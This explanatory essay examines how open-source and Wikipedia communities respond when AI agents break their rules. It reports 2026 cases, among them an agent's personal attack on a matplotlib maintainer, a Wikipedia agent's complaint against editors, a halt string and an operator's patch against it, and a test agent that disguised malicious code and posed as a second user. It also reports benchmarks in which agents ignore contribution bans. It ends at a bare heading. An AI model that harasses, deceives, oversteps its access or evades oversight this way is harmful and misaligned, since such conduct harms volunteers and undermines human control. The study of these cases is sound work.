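# How communities should respond in public when an AI agent breaks their rules

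## What does a public response to a violation do, and what changes when the violator is an AI agent?

Members of volunteer communities such as Wikipedia and open-source software projects enforce the rules themselves, mostly in public. For example, an editor reverts a change and gives a reason, or an administrator announces a ban. A public response is anything a community says or does about a violation where others can see it.

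Until recently, a community could assume that the offender was a person, or a simple program that a person closely supervised. AI agents have weakened that assumption. An AI agent is a language model running in software that lets it take many steps, such as posting, editing or submitting code, with little or no human approval. In February 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*, an agent published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer on the charting library matplotlib, after he closed its code submission. It is not obvious what a public reply to an agent achieves, or for whom.

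In a software project, a maintainer is a person, often a volunteer, who decides what enters the project. A contributor proposes a change to the code by submitting a pull request, which the maintainers accept or reject, usually in a public thread. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, calls sorting and reviewing pull requests a thankless task. A code of conduct is a project's written statement of how participants must treat one another. An AI agent has an operator, who sets it up and runs it, and a developer, the company or group that trained the model inside it. The operator and developer are rarely the same party, and both may be unaware that the community exists.

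### Norms and sanctions

A norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about how members of a community should behave. A sanction is a penalty or restriction, from a warning to a permanent ban, that the community imposes for breaking a norm. Many public responses contain hardly any sanction. For example, a maintainer who closes a pull request with a link to the contribution rules is mostly explaining a norm.

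*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes two meanings of "norm". A descriptive norm is what most people do, and an injunctive norm is what most people approve or disapprove of. Descriptive norms influence people because others' behaviour is evidence of what is likely to work, while injunctive norms influence them through the prospect of social reward or punishment. The two are easy to confuse because people mostly do what their neighbours approve of.

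A public rebuke can send two conflicting messages. Suppose a maintainer writes that this is the fortieth machine-written pull request of the month and that the project does not want them. Readers learn that the project disapproves of these pull requests, but also that many people are sending them. According to the theory of Cialdini and colleagues, readers act on whichever message has their attention, because norms guide behaviour mainly when people are attending to them. This also explains why a rule in a guide that nobody opens may have no effect, and why a visible reply where the violation happened might have some.

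Communities also want more than one thing from a sanction. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo and colleagues (2025) distinguish four functions: deterring others, satisfying the human wish for justice after a harm, removing a faulty participant from operation, and reforming the offender through corrective feedback. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) emphasises reform, treating learning, trust and better future behaviour as the broader purpose of accountability, beyond blame. Blocking an account removes it from the site whether or not its owner minds, but deterrence needs somebody who foresees the penalty and wants to avoid it, and reform needs somebody who will still be taking part afterwards.

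When a human breaks a rule, the same person reads the reply, bears the consequences and decides what to do next time. With an AI agent, different parts of a system, and in some cases different people, fill these roles.

### How an agent is put together

The bottom layer of an AI agent is the language model. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that the developer sets during training. Training starts with pretraining on very large collections of text, followed by post-training, which shapes the model into an assistant. In an ordinary deployment the weights stay fixed while people use the model, so arguing with it doesn't change them. The context, which is the text the model receives as input at each step, does change, and information about the present situation can affect the output only if it is in the context.

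The operator's software assembles that context and carries out the actions the model generates. OpenClaw, the open-source program that ran the matplotlib agent, is a convenient example because most of its parts are plain text files anyone can read. The Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide to running them, describes the files as a scaffold that gives a language model a persistent identity, memory and abilities. In the standard layout, documented in OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, one file holds operating instructions, another (named SOUL.md) holds persona and tone, and a third describes the user. Daily logs and an optional long-term file serve as memory. On the first turn of a new session, OpenClaw inserts the main instruction files into the prompt, trimming any that are too long. The model also has tools for reading and editing files and for running commands, which it can use to reach sites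 such as GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code.

An operator can switch an agent to another company's model by changing one line in the configuration and leaving everything else in its files as it was. The anonymous operator of the matplotlib agent did something similar. In the account that Shambaugh published in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator described switching between several models from several providers. The operator also described having the agent schedule its own reminders to check mentions, find projects and open pull requests.

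The term "the agent" is therefore imprecise. Two sessions can share a persona and a memory but run on different weights, and thousands of otherwise unrelated agents can run on the same weights. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article on assigning responsibility among such systems, traces an agent's goals to six inputs: the training data, the examples and rewards used in alignment training, the rewards for solving checkable tasks, the system prompt, the user's prompt, and the environment. A maintainer's reply is part of the environment, which is the only input the community can directly affect, because the developer controls the training and the operator controls the prompts.

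### Where a rebuke could leave a trace

Suppose a maintainer replies to a pull request by saying that the project does not accept code from unsupervised agents. The reply can have its most immediate effect in the agent's current session. If the software fetches the thread, the reply becomes part of the context and can change the agent's next action. This effect is short-lived. OpenClaw stores transcripts of old sessions, but it starts each new session from its instruction files, which don't include those transcripts.

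An agent retains a lesson after a session only if the lesson is saved to a file. The default instructions in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* include the warning that "mental notes do not survive a restart", along with directions to document mistakes and record lessons in the operating instructions. But the model must first recognise the episode as a mistake, and its persona file may influence that judgement. The matplotlib agent's persona file contained the line "Don't stand down" and a warning against letting humans bully it, so the agent might log a rebuke as an injustice. The agent could also save the lesson in the wrong file. To protect privacy, the default instructions confine the long-term memory file to private sessions with the operator, so a lesson about public manners saved there would not load in group chats or other shared settings, whereas one saved in the operating instructions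 would load every time.

The operator can also act through those operating instructions. An operator who hears of the trouble can add a rule, rewrite the persona, withdraw a tool or shut the agent down, and the change lasts until somebody reverses it. But the operator's instructions are not clearly separate from the agent's memory. As Shambaugh points out, both the human and the agent can edit the persona file, and the default version contains text inviting the agent to do so.

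The last place is the weights of a later model. Developers gather much of their pretraining text from the web, and a thread included in that text can slightly change what the trained model tends to produce. Such a trace would reach agents whose operators had never heard of the dispute. It is also the least certain of the four, since the text must be open to the developer's crawlers, pass the developer's filters, and still affect the model among trillions of other words. The first step can fail by accident. Shambaugh's blog, which has the fullest account of the matplotlib case, blocks AI scrapers, and he spent some time trying to turn the block off but couldn't find out how.

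### Four audiences

A public response thus has four possible audiences, and each has its own route from words to behaviour.

| Audience | Route by which a response could change behaviour | What would have to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The reply enters its context and perhaps a file that later sessions load | The software fetches the reply; the model gives it weight against the operator's instructions; a useful version of the lesson goes into the right file |
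| The operator | The operator sees the reply, or the agent reports it, and changes the instructions or stops the agent | The operator is paying attention, has some reason to care, and knows what to change |
| Bystanders | They learn what the community disapproves of and that it acts on its disapproval | They see the response, notice the disapproval more than the frequency of the violation, and believe that the rule covers them |
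| Future models | A developer trains a later model on the page | Crawlers can reach the page, filters keep it, there is enough similar text to matter, and post-training does not undo the effect |

A different agent that opens the same thread six months later belongs in the first row. It reads the old reply as part of its context, so the reply can influence it without any retraining. People often confuse this with the effect on future models, which requires a company to train a model on the reply, knowingly or not.

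A public response's effect on bystanders changes less than its other effects when the violator is an AI agent. Human readers can learn a rule by seeing it enforced, whoever broke it, though they may conclude that it applies only to bots.

### What human sanctions rely on

When informal punishment works on people, it does so partly because they naturally have lasting identities. A person can't easily change their face or circle of acquaintances to escape a bad reputation. Leibo and colleagues call this "identity friction" and observe that agents lack it. A sanctioned agent may be able to copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a failed firm reopen under another name to escape its debts.

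Arbel and colleagues split the identity problem into thin and thick identity. Thin identity ties an agent's action to the human who should answer for it. Thick identity picks out the agent itself, as a unit that has stable, coherent goals and could respond to a penalty. They illustrate thick identity with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna takes the blame for everything Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishment will never deter Betty. Punishing one twin also doesn't work if they share a single goal and are content so long as either is free to pursue it. An account ban can fail in both ways, because it may hit an account that no longer matters to anyone or only one of several agents pursuing the same task.

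Reputation depends on identity, and here it is possible to be more exact. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model reputation as capital that brings its holder future business. The capital has a level, *F*, and a maturity, *M*, the amount of evidence behind the level; an excellent rating from three customers is worth less than the same rating from three thousand. At each point the holder can behave honestly or cash in, taking a quick gain and starting again from a penalised position. In a simplified notation, let *L* be the future value that misconduct destroys, *κ* the cost of getting re-established, *S* any deposit the offender forfeits, and *G* the immediate gain. Reputation holds the agent in check only if

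*L* + *κ* + *S* > *G*.

The model concerns markets, and an agent that submits free code has no customers to lose, but the comparison is still useful. *L* is small for a new account, *κ* is small because an account is easy to replace, and volunteer projects do not usually take deposits, so the left side can be close to zero. Even a tiny *G*, which might be only the operator's amusement, can then make a violation worthwhile. A long record raises *L* but does not settle the matter, because people entrust more to an agent with a good reputation, which also raises *G*.

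A public response can also work through fear of exclusion. Adam Schiavi, a physician and bioethicist, argues in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* that an agent can simulate regret but "cannot truly bear sanction". Arbel and colleagues deny that a sanction needs to hurt. On their view, any competent goal-directed system changes its behaviour when its options become better or worse for its goal, so a penalty will work on an agent, conscious or not, if it impedes the agent's goal and the agent learns of it while running. This seems right, but it helps a court more than a volunteer project. A court might seize the money or computing power that an agent needs for everything it does, while a project can only exclude the agent from its own work. An agent instructed to fix bugs wherever it finds them can most easily respond to a ban by moving to the next project, so the ban barely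 impedes its goal.

A reply can affect an agent without being a penalty. Models generate their output from the text they are given, so the agent may treat "please do not comment here again" as an instruction.

The last support is that each act takes a person time and effort. Somebody who writes a thousand-word denunciation of a maintainer spends an evening on it and may reconsider halfway through. An agent can produce the same text using only computation, while the maintainer still has to spend time reading and answering it. Closing a pull request punishes a human contributor a little by wasting their work, but that part of the sanction nearly disappears when the contributor is an agent.

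Operators are people or organisations, so they have the vulnerabilities that their agents lack, but a community has to identify an operator before it can sanction them. Shambaugh argues that institutions such as hiring, journalism and law assume that someone can trace every action to an individual, and an agent acting under an invented name breaks that link unless its operator chooses to restore it. The community needs what Arbel and colleagues call "thin identity", a link from the agent to its operator, but often has only a username.

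### Adversaries without intent

An agent can be an adversary, in the sense that its actions work against a community, even when nobody wished the community harm. Arbel and colleagues expect some harm to come from people who direct their agents to do damage. They also expect harm without a hostile human, from people who are careless in training, configuring or using agents, and from agents that pursue misaligned goals despite everyone's best efforts.

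The matplotlib agent's persona file shows that instructions with little hostility in them can lead to an attack. The file was a page of plain English, boastful and combative in places, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get models past their safety training. Its "only real rule" was not to be obnoxious or leak private material. Shambaugh was struck mainly by how ordinary the file was. He could not tell whether the operator had written the combative lines or the agent had added them, and he put the chance that the operator had directed the attack at one in five.

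A maintainer who replies on the day of a violation may not know whether it was caused by a careless operator, a malicious one, or the model's training. The cause affects what the reply can achieve. A careless operator may be glad of the correction, but a malicious one may take the outcry as a sign of success. If the fault lies in the model's training, even a conscientious operator can only restrain the model. The developer would have to fix it, and the thread may never mention them.

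## What happened when agents broke the rules of volunteer communities in 2026?

### The matplotlib pull request

Matplotlib has about 130 million downloads a month. Shambaugh writes that by the start of 2026 its volunteers were struggling to keep up with a surge of low-quality code from AI tools, and the project had begun to require that a human who understood the change vouch for any new code. Easy tasks labeled "good first issue" were also unsuitable for agents, because maintainers set them aside so that beginners could learn how the project works by solving them. Shambaugh had prepared one of these tasks himself. He noticed that swapping one array function for another would speed up certain operations, measured the gain and described the solution, which took him longer than making the change would have.

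On 10 February 2026 an agent named MJ Rathbun, posting from the GitHub account crabby-rathbun, took up the task. According to Rathbun's *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), the agent first ran a script that replaced all 52 uses of the old function across 20 files, and the automated build failed almost immediately. It then cut the change down to the few places where it had checked that the swap was safe. The pull request description, cached in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, cites speed gains of 24% and 36% and credits them to Shambaugh's benchmarks in the original issue.

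Shambaugh closed the pull request, explaining that the issue was "intended for human contributors". Within hours the agent had published a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It had gone through his past contributions and used them to accuse him of hypocrisy. The post attributed his decision to insecurity and fear of competition, called it discrimination, and presented invented details as fact. According to Shambaugh, the agent had also searched the internet for personal information about him and used it to argue that he was "better than this". The agent then linked to the post from the closed pull request and wrote "Judge the code, not the coder" in a comment that Willison reproduces.

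Another post from the same day, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), is closer to a work log. It lists the commands the agent used to look up Shambaugh's record, under the note "Research the target", and its lessons learned include "Research is weaponizable". The listed next steps were to watch whether Shambaugh backed down, consider appealing to the other maintainers, and document future incidents in support of rights for AI contributors. A model's explanation of its own conduct can be made up afterwards, so the log is doubtful evidence of why the agent attacked. It is better evidence of what the agent was going to do next, because a later session could have read the plan and carried it out.

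The agent's main grievance, also in the log, was that the project had merged a 25% speed-up from Shambaugh but refused a 36% speed-up from the agent. This was a weak argument even on merit alone. The 36% figure came from Shambaugh's benchmarks, and after further discussion the maintainers decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worthwhile, so they would not have merged the change from anyone.

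Shambaugh answered on the pull request, explaining the policy and placing responsibility for the agent on whoever had deployed it. The agent then published an apology, also dated 11 February, which is preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*. It wrote that it had "crossed a line" and that its response had been "personal and unfair". It accepted that maintainers have good reasons for limiting contributions and promised to read project policies before contributing in future, but it didn't take down the attack.

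It is hard to know what prompted the agent's apology. The thread under the pull request had filled with criticism, which the agent could read, and that alone may have been enough. So may a message from the operator, who later came forward anonymously and told Shambaugh that they had replied "you should act more professional" when the agent reported the bad reception.

After apologizing, the agent ended its campaign against Shambaugh but kept submitting code to other open-source projects and blogging about it. In a later comment, it mentioned guidance to stop wasting effort on arguments with maintainers, but also indicated that it had written that guidance and deployed itself. Shambaugh thought the comment was too confused to rely on. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down and asked GitHub to leave the account in place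 as a public record. The account then became inactive.

### Who wrote the attack?

Many readers doubted that an agent had done this by itself. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged" agent and points to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where humans clearly produced much of the activity. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction, review or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent.

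His case for the 75% begins with the activity data. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and the attack appeared eight hours in. The research and the long posts came too fast for a person working by hand. The posts also have the usual marks of machine prose, whereas the operator's statement has spelling mistakes, a wandering argument and a different kind of apostrophe, as though someone had typed it in a word processor. The operator and the agent both said that correction came only afterwards. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if somebody were using it to troll, and there was little reason to expect the post to attract attention.

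Shambaugh's 20% rests mostly on how little anyone can check. The operator is anonymous, apologised half-heartedly and may have made up the persona file they shared. The only public logs are of the agent's actions on GitHub. The operator could have sent messages at any time during the 59 hours, and waited six days to come forward. Somebody also launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within an hour or two of the story spreading on the forum Hacker News, which would be a motive, although Shambaugh suspects unconnected opportunists were behind it. For the remaining 5%, he notes that no attack like this had happened before, and cites an early study from Tsinghua University which estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

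The timing, speed and style all indicate that software wrote and posted the text, rather than a person posing as the agent. They are much less useful for deciding whether the operator directed the attack, since a one-line instruction beforehand to hit back would have led to the same round-the-clock activity and the same prose. The evidence on that question is mainly what the operator and the agent said, plus the fact that there was only one attack. So the odds of nearly four to one against the operator having directed it depend heavily on how far one believes an anonymous person with a reason to play down their part.

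Even the 75% figure doesn't settle whether the operator or the agent made the persona file combative. Shambaugh's best guess is that both contributed. A line such as "Your a scientific programming God!" looks human, but many others read like model output, and the operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" got into the file.

Shambaugh thinks people make too much of the question. He argues that personalised harassment has become easy to produce and hard to trace, whichever account is true.

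### How the story spread

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent. These comments were generally more common where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog than where people had read Shambaugh's own post or the full GitHub thread. He doesn't think the commenters were foolish, because the attack was well put together and checking every claim in it would have taken far more work than reading it.

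The figure is Shambaugh's own impression of the comments he saw, and he was the agent's target. The pattern also doesn't prove that the agent's post changed anyone's mind, because people who link only to the agent's blog may already agree with it and may be posting among others who do. Still, the version people met first probably made some difference. Shambaugh assumed it would, so he spent hours on the day of the attack drafting his own account to make it available early. He believes this worked, but points out that he was unusually well placed because he already knew the post's author was an agent, knew how such agents operate, and had time to write.

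The technology news site Ars Technica then published an article on the affair containing quotations from Shambaugh that he had never written or spoken. He guessed that the writers had asked ChatGPT or a similar tool to fetch quotations from his blog, which blocks AI scrapers, and that the tool had made some up when it could not load the page. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. Its senior AI reporter apologised and took responsibility.

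Shambaugh saw the retraction as accountability working properly, because more than 1,300 people commented on the site's statement, they knew whom to be angry with, and the publication had a reputation to repair. MJ Rathbun's operator, still unknown at that point, faced no such pressure.

### TomWikiAssist

Wikipedia's editors dealt with a milder agent a few weeks later. In the first week of March, an account named TomWikiAssist began editing articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting, and created several new ones, without stating that it was an AI. The most complete report of what followed is *TomWikiAssist*, a post on The Wikipedian, a blog about Wikipedia. One new article, on the betting site Long Bets, was competent enough to pass a casual look, but volunteers check every new article, and on 6 March they recognised the writing as machine-made and flagged it.

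The agent soon confirmed that they were right. It added a notice to its user page saying that an AI agent operated the account and took responsibility for checking its content. In *Being Flagged* (2026), a blog post from the following day, TomWikiAssist called the warning reasonable and wrote that it should have disclosed what it was at the start. It also mildly defended itself against the standard warning, which is about invented citations. It said that it checked its references against outside databases and that its real mistakes were of other kinds, such as wrong years and doubtful judgements about which subjects deserved an article.

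An administrator blocked the account. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* reports that the stated reason was editing autonomously at scale without the prior approval that Wikipedia requires. Accuracy was not the issue. The agent, TomWikiAssist, didn't contest the block and called this part of the affair "fair" in *The Interrogation*, published on 12 March 2026.

The quarrel began when editors began questioning the agent. A blocked account can normally still write on its own talk page, where editors leave each other messages. Less than a week after the block, the administrator asked there what the agent had been for, in case it was still running. The agent answered at length and named its operator unprompted. When asked whether the operator had told it to edit Wikipedia, the agent replied that he had set a general direction, but that it had picked the articles itself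 and he had not seen the edits before they went live. Another editor asked for the operator's accounts on other sites to confirm his identity, but the agent declined to provide them.

It then wrote what was in effect a formal complaint against that editor, citing Wikipedia's own rules throughout, under a heading that included the words "Conduct concerns". It argued that the editor had been uncivil by calling it a "clanker", a slang insult for robots, had harassed it by trying to shut it down in the middle of a discussion, and had attacked a private individual by asking who its operator was. The block prevented it from taking the complaint to the noticeboard where administrators handle such things, so it asked any uninvolved editor to do so. Administrators responded by removing its access to the talk page as well.

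After that, the agent complained elsewhere. *The Interrogation* presents the editors' questions as hostile and, as The Wikipedian notes, leaves out the complaint that led to the agent losing its talk page. The agent also posted on Moltbook, where another agent offered sympathy and advice. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* brought the story to a wider audience, and the headlines about angry blogs that followed make the posts sound fiercer than they are. *The Interrogation* even calls having a human to hold responsible "a reasonable thing to want".

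It is again uncertain how much of this the agent did unprompted. Its operator, Bryan Jacobs, told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience, and Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) concludes that the agent was performing personhood on its owner's behalf. That may well be right about the blog posts. But Jacobs's remark doesn't obviously cover the complaint on the talk page, which is more interesting because the agent used the community's rules there against the people enforcing them. Some editors suspected a hoax by a human. One of them replied that there was "no meaningful difference in how we proceed" between a capable agent and a person pretending to be one, which seems correct for the purpose of blocking an account.

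### The disputed halt string

Accounts differ on whether an editor managed to shut the agent down. The editor twice posted a string of characters meant to stop the agent by triggering safety features in Claude, the Anthropic model it ran on. The Wikipedian reports that the string worked the first time, when the agent fell silent shortly before the block, but failed the second time. The editor then searched the public history of the agent's code and found evidence that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. TomWikiAssist wrote that the string did not affect its responses, and Gizmodo also reports that it failed. The agent also places both attempts after the block, while The Wikipedian places the first before it.

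The agent's own account is unreliable here, because if the string had cut a session short, the agent would probably have had no chance to save a note about it, and later sessions would not have known. Its silence in early March is not strong evidence either, because another editor blocked the account at about that time and the agent may have had nothing more to do there. The change in the code is the most specific evidence, and it favours The Wikipedian's version, in which a trick worked once and the operator then patched the agent against it.

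A string meant to halt one agent can also stop other chatbots. When Shambaugh asked several chatbots to research his own case, their safety filters often ended the conversation, and he assumed the subject was too sensitive. Two commenters on his blog suggested instead that people had posted the halt string all over MJ Rathbun's pages, so chatbots that read those pages stopped too.

### HermeneuticMind

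On 19 March, Wikipedia editors reported a second suspected agent to the administrators. The account, HermeneuticMind, had been making machine-written edits to a range of articles and ignoring warnings. It connected through residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections, making it harder to trace. The account stopped editing when it was reported, and an administrator blocked it. It made no admission and filed no complaint, and no blog post followed.

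The Wikipedian treats HermeneuticMind as the less cooperative type of agent, and in one sense it was, since TomWikiAssist answered when people wrote to it. But HermeneuticMind took up much less of people's time once editors had caught it. Nobody has publicly established who ran it or why it stopped. The operator may have noticed the report and switched it off, or abandoned the account for a new one, and it may not have been an autonomous agent.

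### Later in the year

The agents in the spring cases were hobby projects, but some of the later ones belonged to large organisations. According to researchers, a campaign in May flooded RubyGems, a public code repository, with malicious packages. Johnson (2026), in *Researchers say OpenAI agents were behind May hacking campaign targeting RubyGems*, reported in September that OpenAI had confirmed its agents were responsible.

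The best-documented case of an agent putting pressure on community members came from a test in July. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was measuring how well several models could solve a difficult hacking exercise. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and a model from OpenAI took the other two.

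In the most serious incident, an agent running Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a small open-source project. It wrongly believed the project was a way into the system it was supposed to break into. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), which draws on reporting by Reuters, describes how Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer in the public thread that the code was malicious. The agent altered the code to look harmless, said the earlier version was left over from private testing, and kept urging the maintainer to accept it. It then used a second account it had created to pose as a satisfied user who had reviewed the code independently.

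*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one of the agent's replies, "I don't think your warning is fair". Constantin says the agent was replying to a maintainer, but SC Media attributes the warning to Demir. An honest contributor might write something similar after being falsely accused. Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI, and he began to doubt his conclusion when two accounts contradicted him. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and found that he had been right. The maintainer closed the pull request.

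AISI urges caution in interpreting these findings. The conditions differed greatly from those in which the public uses these models, and in a number of runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. AISI also cannot tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people and when it thought they were part of the exercise. The episode is therefore good evidence that a model can do such things without specific prompting, but a poor guide to how often maintainers will face them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the behaviour occurred again in fully simulated tests of a newer model, and more often than in earlier OpenAI models.

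The public objections did not alert the agent's operator. AISI discovered the activity, which ran from 25 to 28 July, because its security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving the test system. The agents also passed accounts to each other. One left public messages offering to cooperate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and agents in later runs found and used them. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) therefore classes the episode as a failure of a group of agents. When a familiar account returns to a community, the agent using it may never have seen the earlier argument.

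### How the cases compare

| Agent | Disclosure | Escalation | Community's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun | Openly an agent; operator anonymous | Personal attack on a maintainer, then an apology | Closed the pull request and replied in the thread | Code refused; agent continued elsewhere, then went quiet |
| TomWikiAssist | Only after a warning; later named its operator | Complaint against an editor, then outside posts | Warning, block, questions, loss of talk page | Shut out of Wikipedia |
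| HermeneuticMind | None | None known | Report to administrators, then a block | Silence |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | None; posed as different people | Arguments and a false supporter | Public warning from a student; maintainer refused the code | Code refused; AISI stopped the tests |

Disclosure affects how much is known about these cases. Most of the public evidence comes from the two agents that admitted to being agents, both of which kept blogs, or from people answering them. HermeneuticMind appears in a few sentences of one article, and an agent that edits without being caught would not appear anywhere. The known cases therefore probably exaggerate how often agents fight back.

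When agents did escalate, they used accusations of bias, a complaint under the civility rules and a favourable second opinion from another user. Communities are used to taking these seriously from people, and they normally deserve a hearing. None of them got the agent what it wanted. Matplotlib did not take the code, Wikipedia's block stood, and the maintainer in the AISI case refused the pull request. But responding still took up volunteers' time. Shambaugh spent hours writing, and Demir reinvestigated something he had already worked out.

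Arguing with the agents had a limited effect on them. MJ Rathbun's apology is the only visible change of course that a public reply might have caused, and it did not stop the agent from approaching other projects. TomWikiAssist agreed that its block was fair but kept disputing everything else about it until administrators took away its talk page. When Demir challenged the Mythos 5 agent, it changed its story and considered adopting a new identity. Its activity ended when AISI shut down the runs.

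## Do agents read and follow the rules a community posts?

In its apology, MJ Rathbun promised to read projects' policies before contributing. Such policies are now common, and *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) counts 281 of them among popular projects, 14.9% of which forbid AI in code contributions. If agents found and followed these rules, maintainers would have far fewer violations to answer in public. The evidence so far is that coding agents rarely look for the rules, and that most carry on even when shown a ban.

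### RepoComplianceBench

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) presents the most direct test, a benchmark called RepoComplianceBench. The researchers collected 455 written rules about AI from 102 open-source communities and kept four types. "Refuse" rules ban AI contributions. "Disclose" rules require contributors to state that they used AI, and "verify" rules require them to run certain checks before submitting. "Handoff" rules reserve a step, such as opening the pull request, for a human. The researchers then chose 106 simple issues from 49 repositories, each fixed only after the relevant rule was in place.

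For each run, the researchers restored the repository to its state before the fix, so that the agent couldn't find the answer in the project's history. They told the agent to resolve the issue, and it had to produce the code change and a pull request description. They tested four agents: DeepSeek-V4-Pro running in OpenCode, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 running in Claude Code. A program checked simple facts about each run, and a language model judged the rest and had to cite evidence for every answer. A run counted as a refusal only if the agent stated that it was declining because the project does not accept AI contributions. GPT-5.3-Codex ended 19 runs without contributing anything, but none were refusals because it had failed to solve the problem each time.

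The agents first worked unaided. In the "reminder" condition, the researchers added a sentence telling the agent to comply with the repository's AI policy to AGENTS.md, an instruction file that agent software loads at the start of a session. In the "quote" condition, they put the rule itself in that file. In the "feedback" condition, if an unaided run had broken a rule, they sent the agent one message in the same session, naming the clause and asking for a correction. The table shows the lowest and highest compliance among the four agents. The feedback column also counts runs that complied without feedback.

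| Rule | Unaided | Reminder | Quote | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0% | 0–3% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose | 17–40% | 14–60% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Verify | 4–92% | 8–84% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Handoff | 0% | not estimated | not estimated | 0–33% |

Agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 unaided runs (3.5%), excluding tasks where the software loaded the rule automatically. Agents that never opened the file committed 242 of the 248 violations in those runs. The unaided figures for disclosure and verification therefore mostly reflect the agents' habits. GPT-5.5 runs checks whether or not a project requires them, while GPT-5.3-Codex usually doesn't run them.

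Feedback restored most of the missing disclosures and nearly all the missing checks, but GPT-5.3-Codex reached only 55% on disclosure because it often named the wrong company, for example by signing its work as Claude. Some agents also ticked a box certifying that nobody had used AI. Reminders and quotations helped three of the four agents with disclosure but made little difference to verification, although the paper's abstract lists both as responding to all three kinds of help.

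The abstract's further claim that agents never refused to contribute under any condition is true only of the unaided runs. GPT-5.5 refused once in 30 runs after a reminder and three times in 30 with the ban quoted. After feedback, Sonnet 4.6 withdrew its contribution in 7 of 30 cases, DeepSeek in 4 of 27 and GPT-5.3-Codex in 2 of 30, while GPT-5.5 never withdrew its work. Perhaps Yang and colleagues did not count withdrawing finished work as refusing, but GPT-5.5's four refusals would still contradict the abstract.

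The samples are small, and the researchers point out that 0 of 30 is compatible with a true rate as high as 11.6%, and the 0 of 9 that most agents scored on handoff with a rate as high as 33.6%. The test of refusal is also rather strict. The agents worked in a sandbox and submitted nothing, so the researchers counted a finished patch with a pull request description as a breach of the ban. An agent might reasonably prepare a patch and leave its operator to decide whether to send it. But that doesn't excuse what happened in the feedback runs, where agents mostly didn't withdraw even after learning exactly which rule they had broken, though they were free to.

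### Newer models and evidence from the field

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the ban test on the several generations of models released since. The most similar test is a benchmark from October, which Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*. They turned 823 rules from the documentation of 12 projects into small programs that check an agent's work, then gave 500 tasks to four models, each running in two different agent programs. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna, came out in July 2026.

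Agents still rarely read the policy documents, even though the researchers gave them the address and told them to look there first. They tried to fetch a document in 28.9% of runs and obtained some policy text in 12.6%. Rules on AI contributions had the lowest compliance of any category, 15% in one agent program and 21% in the other. When the researchers put all the rules in a local file and told the agents to read it, these figures rose to 27% and 31%. Compliance with rules about commits, such as how to word their summaries, rose much further, from about 60% to almost 90%.

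Agents score low on AI rules partly because eighteen of the checks, most of them drawn from AI policies, require something only a human can provide, such as a person's statement that they have read and understood the change. An agent working alone can pass these only by stopping. The benchmark shows that agents still seldom find the rules, but it doesn't report results for bans separately, so it can't show whether newer models refuse more often.

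An agent needs to read each project's rules because it can't reliably guess them from another project's. Dang and colleagues found that only 12 of 823 rules closely resembled a rule in another project, and some conflicted. For example, Django requires an issue number in the commit message, while Flask prohibits one.

Some agents do read contribution guides. The project awesome-mcp-servers, a popular list of tools for AI agents, was receiving dozens of pull requests a day. According to Glama's *Open Source Has a Bot Problem* (2026), its maintainer added a note to the contribution guide promising to merge automated agents' pull requests faster if the titles included three robot emojis. In the next 24 hours, 21 of 40 new pull requests had the emojis, so the benchmark's 3.5% doesn't apply everywhere. Agents submitting an entry to a list probably need the guide to learn the format, whereas an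 agent fixing a bug can finish without it. The note also offered to help the agents with something they were already trying to do, which was to get their pull requests merged.

### Why agents add a step but do not stop

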